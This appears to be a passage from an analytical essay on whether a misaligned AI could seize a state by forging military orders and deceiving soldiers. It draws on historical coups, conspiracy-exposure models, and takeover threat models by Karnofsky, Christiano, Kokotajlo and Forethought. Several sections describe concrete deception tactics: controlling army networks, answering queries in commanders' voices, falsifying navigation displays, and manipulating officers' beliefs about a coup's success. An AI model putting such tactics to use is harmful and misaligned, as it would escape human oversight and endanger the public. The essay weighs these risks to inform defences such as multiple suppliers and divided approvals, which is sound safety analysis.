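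It is hard to say how much of this the radios caused. Conscripts had little wish to prolong the war, and many senior officers were already hesitating. But after the speech, a private who refused his colonel was obeying the head of state, not just acting on his own doubts, and he knew that the men around him had heard the same order.

The generals in the Algiers putsch did not hide their identities, so the case is a better guide to how soldiers stop obeying than to how long a forged order would deceive them. Even though the putsch was open, nearly two days passed before de Gaulle's speech. During that time, the generals controlled the transmitter in Algiers but not stations across the Mediterranean.

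### A simple model of exposure

Suppose n people receive orders in a deceptive operation, and each has a probability p of exposing it on any given day. One person fails to expose it that day with probability 1 − p. If they all act independently, the probability that the deception survives for t days is

(1 − p)^(nt)

If each of 1,000 soldiers has a 1 in 1,000 chance per day of exposing the deception, it has about a 37% chance of surviving one day and a 5% chance of surviving three. With a company of 150, those chances rise to 86% and 64%. When the daily chance per soldier is small, survival depends almost entirely on that chance multiplied by the number of soldiers. An operation with ten times as many soldiers therefore needs orders that are one tenth as likely to give it away to have the same chance of staying hidden.

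Nobody has measured p for soldiers. It also depends on the task, since a platoon guarding a transmitter has little to notice until the technicians complain.

#### When everyone uses the same system

The assumption of independence fails if the soldiers all get their information from one place. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the army's shared map and message system shows everyone a consistent false picture, so nobody notices. Otherwise the picture has flaws, and each soldier has a 2 in 1,000 chance per day of exposing the deception, so the average daily chance per soldier is still 1 in 1,000.

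| | Survives 1 day | Survives 3 days | Survives 30 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 independent soldiers | 37% | 5% | Almost 0% |
| 1,000 soldiers on one system | 57% | 50% | 50% |

A thousand soldiers looking at the same false map are no more likely to discover the deception than one. Adding soldiers makes discovery more likely only if some of them have a different source of information, such as a window or a foreign radio station. More generally, if each of n soldiers independently has a chance p of discovering the deception in each of t periods, the deception survives with probability (1 − p)^(nt). This function is convex in p, so uncertainty about p raises the deception's average chance of survival above what the average p would suggest.

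#### Who has to hear about it

Noticing a deception ends it only if the news reaches someone whom others believe and who can act. If only a fraction q of discoveries get that far, the deception's chance of surviving becomes (1 − pq)^(nt). With q at 10% and the thousand independent soldiers, the deception has a 90% chance of surviving one day and a 74% chance of surviving three.

Cambodia shows how small q can be. Knight's superiors already knew the reports were false, so they learned nothing from his misgivings. Beecher put the story in a leading newspaper after 52 days, but the deception lasted another four years, until a senator with the power to ask questions got a truthful answer from a general. In Algiers, by contrast, de Gaulle spoke directly to the people whose obedience mattered, and they had no reason to doubt his authority.

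### Grimes's model of conspiracies

The best-known model of this kind is by a physicist, Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*. He wanted to know how long large conspiracies could keep a secret if, for example, NASA had faked the Moon landings. He gave the probability L that a conspiracy of N people has failed after t years as

L = 1 − e^(−tφ), where φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Here p is the chance that one conspirator gives the secret away in a year, by accident or on purpose. He estimated it from three real scandals, assuming that each had at least an even chance of exposure by the time it came out.

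| Secret | People counted | Years until exposure | Estimated p per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PRISM, a US internet surveillance programme | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 in a million |
| Tuskegee study, which left syphilis patients untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 in a million |
| Misleading FBI forensic evidence | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

Schneier's *The Mathematics of Conspiracy* reports a calculation, using the lowest figure, that a Moon landing hoax would have come out in 3.7 years. The general conclusion was that conspiracies of a thousand people or more quickly become untenable.

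Grimes acknowledged an error in the model five weeks later. If conspirators die or leave over time, φ changes, so the formula has to add it up over the years instead of multiplying it by t. The original curves showed the probability of past exposure falling as conspirators died, which is impossible because an exposed secret cannot become secret again. In *Correction*, Grimes (2016) replaced the formula and said his conclusions stood because they assumed a constant number of people. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* uses the corrected version and treats leaks as independent events.

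In *Reader Comments* on the journal's website, mjrobbins and RichardSJTol (2016) still objected that statisticians had known how to handle changing risks since 1972 and that the values in his model were "completely unsupportable". *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, a later philosophical critique, calls the study seriously flawed and argues that it is hard to know how many covert operations succeed.

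The criticism of the values is fair. Choosing three secrets that came out makes secrets look more likely to leak than they are. Counting every NSA employee as a conspirator has the opposite effect, and Grimes did this deliberately to favour the conspirators. There is no reason to expect the two biases to cancel. His own estimates differ by a factor of 60, so a conspiracy of a thousand people would have an even chance of lasting about 3 years or about 170, depending on the estimate used. With the correction, a one-off event involving about 1,300 participants also has just over a 5% chance of exposure within ten years, which is too low to call the conspiracy "untenable".

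The corrected formula has another problem, which matters when applying it to an army. Grimes uses φ as a rate, but it is the probability of at least one leak in a year, so it can't exceed 1. By his formula, even a billion conspirators would have a 37% chance of keeping a secret for a year and a 99.7% chance of keeping it for a day. The simpler model above doesn't have this limit.

Grimes's value of p describes people who know the secret, so it can't be applied to unwitting participants. For them, p is the chance of noticing something multiplied by the chance of then reporting it. Insiders already know the secret, but they have reasons to keep quiet, such as loyalty or fear of prosecution. A soldier deceived into guarding a telephone exchange is unlikely to notice anything, but if she does, she has no loyalty to the AI. The Russian truck driver whose wife told him to call the police is an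 example.

### How long a deception has to last

Most of these operations did not need to deceive anyone for long. Voigt had to hold Köpenick's town hall only until he had the money and a head start. Each of Corona's false orders had to fool a fighter pilot only until he was in the wrong place. Menu had to stay secret during fourteen months of bombing. It was exposed in 1973, three years after the bombing ended, when exposure could still embarrass the government but was too late to stop any of the raids.

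Seizing a capital takes much longer, because the troops have to keep holding it. Malet would have needed Paris to obey him until a new government was secure, but his deception lasted only five hours. In the imagined operation against a parliament, the six units need to stay at their posts for a day. If they totaled 1,000 soldiers, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing the deception that day, the AI would have a 37% chance of remaining undiscovered. It could improve its chances by sending most of the orders that morning, but any guards it had posted months earlier would already have had that time to question why they were there.

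An even chance of keeping the same 1,000 soldiers deceived for a year would require p to be below about 1 in 500,000 per soldier per day. Grimes's figures for insiders, converted to daily rates, are all lower than that. Insiders who want to protect a secret might therefore plausibly keep it for a year, but it seems much less likely that a thousand unwitting soldiers would go that long without one of them finding out and saying so. An AI that wanted lasting control would need something to replace the deception before it failed, such as human supporters, threats or a position that people could no longer reverse.

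### If an AI controlled the communications

An AI that controlled an army's networks could lower every number in the model that works against it. It could show all the units the same consistent picture, so that their errors would be correlated. It could also delay a lieutenant's query or answer it in the brigade commander's voice, so that few reports reached anyone who could act. Earlier plotters could only block or ignore calls. General Dündar became suspicious in 2016 because he got no answer, and he might not have if a friendly voice had given him a sensible explanation.

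An AI could also keep the secret from some of the people who had to know about Operation Menu, the secret US bombing of Cambodia. Pilots and navigators knew because their instruments showed when they crossed the border. If the AI also controlled the aircraft's navigation displays, it could show them a false position, at least at night or above cloud. It also wouldn't need anyone to burn the papers afterwards, as people did during Menu.

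The physical side of an operation would be harder to falsify. Menu's routine reports gave the true fuel and bomb figures because the next raid depended on them. An AI can enter any number in a database, but a company that receives no food will notice. Soldiers also see what is happening around them, talk to each other and go home on leave. Two officers who have received different explanations from the AI could find out simply by talking.

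Soldiers also get news from outside the army's network. To keep out a broadcast like de Gaulle's, the AI would have to control or jam foreign radio, satellite links and personal telephones. Jamming would alert people, and if it cut the army's own links, the AI could no longer send new orders or correct a story that was going wrong. The AI could instead let the broadcast through and tell the soldiers it was fake. That might convince some of them for a few hours, particularly after warnings about cloned voices, but an official they knew could still drive to the barracks and speak to them in person.

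## Whether a misaligned AI needs fighters of its own

An official who drives to a barracks can talk soldiers out of following a false order, but he could not do that with robots built to obey someone else. This is the plainest reason for a misaligned AI to want fighters of its own. Someone who thinks it could manage without them might argue as follows:

1. To take over a state, an AI needs physical force, or at least needs to stop others from using it.
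2. Armies and police forces already supply force to whoever gives them orders in the accepted way.
3. What they do with that force depends on the orders they receive and what they believe.
4. An AI that controls those orders and beliefs therefore controls the force.
5. So it needs no robot army.

The fourth step claims too much. An AI that secretly adds a telephone exchange to an annex of an order decides where one company stands that night, but not what the company does the next day or what the brigade does when it finds out. The argument needs control that is wide enough and lasts long enough, and the work supporting parts of it differs on where that control would come from.

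### Four sources of the argument

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) begins by defining the kind of AI system whose risks it examines. Such a system makes and carries out plans, and it outperforms the best humans at some tasks that give people power today, such as scientific research, engineering, persuasion, and business, military and political strategy. A system could do most of these tasks through a screen, so by this definition an AI can be dangerous without a body. However, skill at strategy may not be enough to make an army move, because a strategist has very little power if nobody obeys.

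In the Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky tries to show how AI could defeat humanity without having bodies. He assumes that training the first human-level system takes 10³⁰ computing operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computing power used for training could then run copies for a total of 10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, enough for about 300 million copies to work for a year. The US armed forces, including reserves, have less than a hundredth as many people. Each copy could do any work that a person can do remotely, such as writing orders, but could not physically carry them out.

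Karnofsky assumes, for the sake of argument, that these AIs want to overthrow humanity and cooperate to do it. He thinks they could get human help through deception, threats, blackmail or honest promises of good treatment later. Their helpers would rent servers and buy property for an "AI headquarters", and people who might not know whom they were working for would build robots with hidden back doors. He also mentions threatening political leaders and making a deal with a government to defend the headquarters. But to finally overthrow humanity, his AIs use military equipment, biological weapons or control of other people's computers. His account therefore gives more support to the idea that an AI could start without fighters than that it could finish without them.

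In the 2019 essay *What failure looks like*, Paul Christiano doubts that a malicious AI will suddenly overpower everyone. In the first of his two scenarios, machine learning gets people more and more of what they can measure, and the catastrophe unfolds slowly. In the second, training produces influence-seeking behaviour that comes to dominate a system, which then suddenly breaks down. An army could have a mild version of this problem if it kept whichever drafting tool got its orders approved fastest, because this would reward drafts that commanders don't question.

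Christiano adds in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* that large numbers of fast, expert AI systems could make the world hard for humans to understand. This could make it much harder for a staff officer to check a logistics plan, but anyone in the street could still see soldiers outside a parliament, even without knowing why they were there.

### Cortés's allies

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, comes closest to the full argument. He suggests that people should picture humans fighting other humans who have AI advisers, instead of humans fighting robots. The side with advisers wins, but by then the advisers have somehow become the real rulers, and they use the humans who obey them to put down those who don't.

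Kokotajlo's evidence is the speed of three European conquests in the early 1500s. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men. Two years later he attacked the Aztec capital with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies, at least 80 for each Spaniard. Francisco Pizarro arrived in Inca territory with 168 soldiers, and Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand when he captured ports around the Indian Ocean. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo describes military takeover as "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". A conqueror can start small, because each victory brings more allies for the next battle.

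Many readers objected that the conquests were mostly due to disease. Kokotajlo added a caveat that such conquests might need a time of chaos, then withdrew it after reading three long histories. In a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, he pointed out that smallpox also struck Cortés's allies, and that Cortés still had to fight his way into the capital against a huge army. Disease played no part in Afonso's success, but Afonso wanted only ports, not whole empires. Looking only at conquistadors who succeeded also creates a selection problem. When someone asked about those who failed, Kokotajlo recalled perhaps a dozen parties that had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved, and said he did not know the full answer for the rest of the world.

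Even if Kokotajlo is right, Cortés is a poor precedent for deceiving soldiers about who is giving the orders. His allies knew whom they were fighting for, and many joined him because they resented Aztec rule. He also started with his own armed men, so he could win a first battle and give others a reason to join him. An AI with neither robots nor human supporters would have no such force to start with.

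The conquistadors tried something somewhat like an AI-originated order when they ruled through captive emperors. Cortés took the Aztec emperor hostage in his own palace and ruled the capital through him, but the inhabitants rebelled, and the Spaniards had to fight their way out with heavy losses. Pizarro gave orders through a captive Inca emperor for months. The Spaniards later ruled through another Inca, Manco, until he escaped and led a rebellion that destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements. Ruling through captives helped both conquerors a great deal, but when it failed they needed fighters who were loyal to them.

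### Forethought's case for machines

The Forethought report on AI-enabled coups sees the greatest danger in machines that replace soldiers. A fully automated force might let one person stage a coup alone, and the report describes four ways this could happen:

- The army builds its robots to obey one leader above the law.
- A developer gives them a secret loyalty to someone outside the chain of command.
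- Someone with far better hacking tools than everyone else takes control of them.
- Someone secretly builds a private robot force.

All but the last require an army that has already deployed such robots widely. The report is mainly about human plotters, but it also covers a misaligned AI. Plotters might unknowingly use an AI that hides its real goals, and their coup might succeed until the AI seized power from them. In that case, the plotters' own supporters would give the AI the kind of armed core that Cortés had.

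Replacing soldiers with robots would not entirely remove the problem of recognising a bad order. The report discusses what a military AI should do if it lacks the context to judge whether an action is illegal, and the risk that leaders could use AI to write justifications that persuade the robots. A law-abiding robot could be sent to guard a telephone exchange as easily as a lieutenant could. So a misaligned AI would gain reliable fighters from automation only if it controlled their training or had hacked them.

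#### The hacked adviser

Forethought makes one important exception to its focus on machines, an imagined coup in which the army is still mostly human but relies on AI for strategic advice. Several companies sell AI advisers, but one is better than the rest, so most military personnel use it. During a crisis with a foreign power, some senior officials, including the few officers cleared to use the most advanced hacking tools, decide that the civilian government is about to permanently damage national security.

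The plotters use these tools to break into the adviser, which then tells all military personnel at once that a coup has broad support in the armed forces and has already succeeded. The plotters quickly secure the main government buildings and set up an interim government, without serious opposition from anyone in the military.

The adviser does the job that a captured radio station did in older coups, which is to make everyone expect the plotters to win. It doesn't have to convince anyone completely. Suppose an officer who opposes the coup gains b if it fails and loses c if it succeeds, while standing aside costs her nothing either way. If she thinks the coup's chance of success is q, opposing it is worthwhile only when

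(1 − q) × b > q × c, which means q < b / (b + c)

If an officer who opposes a coup would lose four times as much if it succeeds as she would gain if it fails, she will oppose it only while she thinks its chance of success is below 20%. An AI adviser only needs to push her estimate above 20% with a false report. Each officer who waits makes the coup more likely to succeed, which makes the report more accurate. Some officers would defend the constitution whatever the odds, and a few of them in key positions could reverse this effect.

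The plotters' claim that other units support the coup is easy to check by telephone. Every commander knows whether his own unit supports it, so if he calls five others and they all say their units don't, he has good evidence that the adviser is wrong. The Turkish plotters of 2016 announced to every unit that they had taken power, but two corps commanders refused to go along. An AI adviser would be more persuasive than a mass message because it could answer questions and tell each officer that people she trusts have already joined, though she could call those people to check.

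In this scenario, most of the army only has to do nothing while human plotters occupy the buildings. A misaligned AI acting alone would have to find troops to occupy them. It might order one company to protect the ministries from a supposed coup, as the German plotters did in 1944, while telling everyone else that this company belonged to the winning side. The company and the rest of the army would then have been told contradictory stories, and the first conversation between them could expose both.

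### From persuading people to commanding an army

Carlsmith lists persuasion among the skills that bring power, but even a large advantage in it might not be enough to persuade an army. Suppose professional canvassers got 2 people in 100 to give to a charity, and an AI three times as effective got 6. If the AI had the same success rate when recruiting for a secret operation, the other 94 would have heard the request and could report it.

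An officer who moves a company of soldiers needs many other people to go along and has to answer for the result, whereas a donor can give her own money without consulting anyone.

To command an army, an AI would have to get into protected message systems and learn which units were available and what they already knew. It would then have to give hundreds of people consistent explanations for days and deal with every refusal before anyone raised an alarm.

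Forethought judged in April 2025 that AI was still too limited to help much with a coup, and that AI systems trained to deceive their users did so in basic, easily discovered ways. That was well over a year ago, and models have improved since. The espionage campaign that used Claude later in 2025 came closer to this kind of coordination, but humans directed it and it targeted computers rather than soldiers.

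### From seizing power to holding it

Deceived soldiers can turn against whoever deceived them, as Major Remer did in 1944. A misaligned AI that relied on such soldiers would therefore need something to replace the deception before they discovered it.

Machines are one possible replacement for human soldiers. Forethought expects that people who seized power with AI could later replace even their closest allies with AI systems and perhaps rule indefinitely. In the most plausible version of the substitution argument, human soldiers hold a capital, a factory or a data centre only until the AI has robots to take over. This works only if the robots arrive before the soldiers learn that their orders came from an AI. The AI would need the soldiers only briefly in a country that already had large numbers of military robots, but might need them for years in a country with none.

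An AI could instead rely on willing supporters. A commenter on Kokotajlo's talk thought that newly conquered territory costs more than it yields for about a generation, because the conqueror has to keep troops there. Others replied that the Spaniards left most local power structures in place, worked through local elites and took over existing systems of tribute and labour. The Spaniards also favoured some groups, such as the Tlaxcalans, who had fought beside Cortés. An AI might similarly leave ministries, courts and the army's pay office running.

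The Spaniards later broke their treaties with these allies and took control of the whole region. The allies had misjudged what Cortés's side would do after the war, but they had known who he was, so no sudden revelation turned them against him during the fighting. An AI would probably be safer with supporters who knew they were working for it but misjudged its aims than with soldiers who didn't know it was involved. However, it would have to persuade such supporters openly, which would warn everyone else.

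### Rival AI systems and outside observers

Other AI systems might expose the plot. In a Cold Takes essay, Karnofsky answers a similar objection, that many companies and governments will have AI and will balance one another. He replies that this doesn't help if the AIs are willing to work together toward shared goals that differ from humans'. The outcome then depends on how the AIs' total numbers and resources compare with ours. Kokotajlo thinks AIs could take over even while competing fiercely among themselves, just as the conquistadors fought one another throughout their conquests. Cortés, for example, had to defeat a Spanish force sent to arrest him.

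This reply is stronger for conquest than for deception. Cortés's rivals had to beat him in battle, but a rival AI could ruin a plan that depends on secrecy by showing one general the fourth site in an annex and the transcript that lists only three. The rival wouldn't need to be as powerful as the plotting AI, as long as it could see the evidence and the general believed it. If the AIs all cooperated, this safeguard would not exist.

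Competition could also make an AI act sooner. *Cortes AI Risk and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors* lists several assumptions behind the Cortés analogy, including that rival AIs emerge and that some of them foresee becoming weaker relative to the others. An AI in that position might try a plan with poor odds because it expects its odds to get worse. Even if the attempt failed, people could die in it.

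Forethought recommends that AI systems alert independent people if someone asks for help with a coup. It also recommends logging how people use AI and reviewing the logs later, because some misuse becomes visible only over many sessions. Such reviews could help detect an operation divided into routine orders, each of which would look harmless on its own. But a misaligned AI would not report itself, so a separate system would have to read the logs.

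Foreign governments could also notice a takeover and respond. A reader of Kokotajlo's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum asked why small, capable groups don't take over weak countries more often today. The reader's suggested explanations included punishment by leading nations, the personal risk to people who already hold power, and the possibility that some takeovers happen quietly, for instance through blackmail. Prison would not deter an AI the way it deters a general, but a foreign government could still cut off the AI's computers or money, or isolate the country it had seized.

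### Takeover without soldiers

An AI might not use soldiers at all. Kokotajlo said that an AI takeover would probably be mostly non-military, and in Christiano's slow scenario nobody needs to storm a building. Karnofsky describes AIs that could make money, break into computers and develop weapons for a long time before they fought anyone. Sending a company of soldiers to a telephone exchange creates 150 witnesses, while a successful hack creates none, so a capable AI would often have good reason to leave the army alone.

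Soldiers would still matter to a misaligned AI because they could stop it. Governments can send troops to close a data centre or guard a power station, and the AI would want them to stay in barracks or go somewhere else. Keeping soldiers away is easier than getting them to attack. If they receive a false report that the data centre is empty, they don't have to do anything suspicious, and they may never learn that they should have acted.

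An AI might also get some protection without deceiving any police officer or soldier. Karnofsky points out that an AI headquarters would officially belong to humans, so the authorities might find it hard to detect. The police would presumably remove trespassers from it as they would from any warehouse. They would be protecting the AI unknowingly, but on lawful orders from human superiors. Relying on police instead of its own fighters would take the AI very little skill, but the protection would end once a government understood what was in the building and decided to act.

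The first step of the argument is therefore only loosely true. To take control of a state, an AI has to deal with the state's armed forces somehow, but it may not need to command them.

### Several AI suppliers

Forethought recommends that armies buy AI from several independent projects, so that a hidden loyalty in one supplier's systems could not compromise the whole force. The proposal is mainly about robots, but the same idea applies to AI advisers and drafting tools.

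| Arrangement | Chance that at least one is compromised | Chance that all are |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One supplier for the whole army | 5% | 5% |
| Three unrelated suppliers, each advising a third of the army | 14% | About 1 in 8,000 |
| Three suppliers that all use the same underlying model, which has a 5% chance of being compromised | 5% | 5% |

Using three unrelated suppliers of AI advisers instead of one makes it far less likely that every unit gets false advice, but nearly three times as likely that some do. Three suppliers are probably still safer. A few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup, but those coups succeeded when other forces did not intervene, and here the other two-thirds of the army would still be getting sound advice.

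A better arrangement might be to give each important headquarters two advisers and investigate when they disagree. If the suppliers are unrelated, the chance that both advisers are compromised is only 1 in 400. But honest advisers will often disagree, and a busy staff may settle into following the better one.

The third row of the table is the serious problem. Forethought warns that having several robot makers achieves little if they all use AI from the same project. Dung and Mai make a related point about AI alignment, where researchers hope that several imperfect safety techniques will back one another up. This works less well the more the techniques' failures are correlated. Different companies train their models on much of the same text, often with similar methods, so their models could share a fault even if the companies share nothing else. All the advisers could also read the same false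 report of saboteurs, whichever companies supplied them.

A competitive market alone won't give armies this diversity. Forethought's scenario has several suppliers, but most people choose the best one. An army would have to assign some units an adviser it knew was worse, which could get people killed in a war. A reasonable compromise would be to let combat units use the best system and to require a second, unrelated one for orders that concern the capital, the government or civilian communications.

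### Divided authority over troops

Forethought also wants no single person to control enough military AI to stage a coup, and suggests two ways to ensure this. Lower-level human officers could each command a small group of autonomous weapons, so that a general could use a large force only by going through them. Alternatively, a large force could act together only after several people had approved its orders. Bigger changes of objective would need more approvals, and a court might be able to veto unlawful orders.

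Armies already have the first arrangement in their chain of command. It protects well against a general whose subordinates can see what he is doing, but less well against an AI that has deceived the general and gives each subordinate a harmless piece of the operation. The second arrangement could help more. For example, a country could require both the army's commander and a civilian official outside the defence ministry to approve any troop movement into the capital. The AI would then have to deceive two people who work in different buildings and talk to different colleagues.

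The second approval adds little if both people rely on the same summary, because the AI could deceive them both with one convincing report about saboteurs. The civilian official should therefore get information from another source, such as the police, and ask who first reported the threat. This takes time, so an army would need an exception for enemy attacks, and a misaligned AI would then have a reason to invent an attack.

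Extra approvals could also help an AI keep troops where they were. If three people had to agree before soldiers could relieve a besieged parliament, the AI could stop the rescue by deceiving any one of them. Lawmakers could reduce this danger by giving parliament its own power to call for troops and by requiring fewer approvals to withdraw soldiers from a public building than to send them there.
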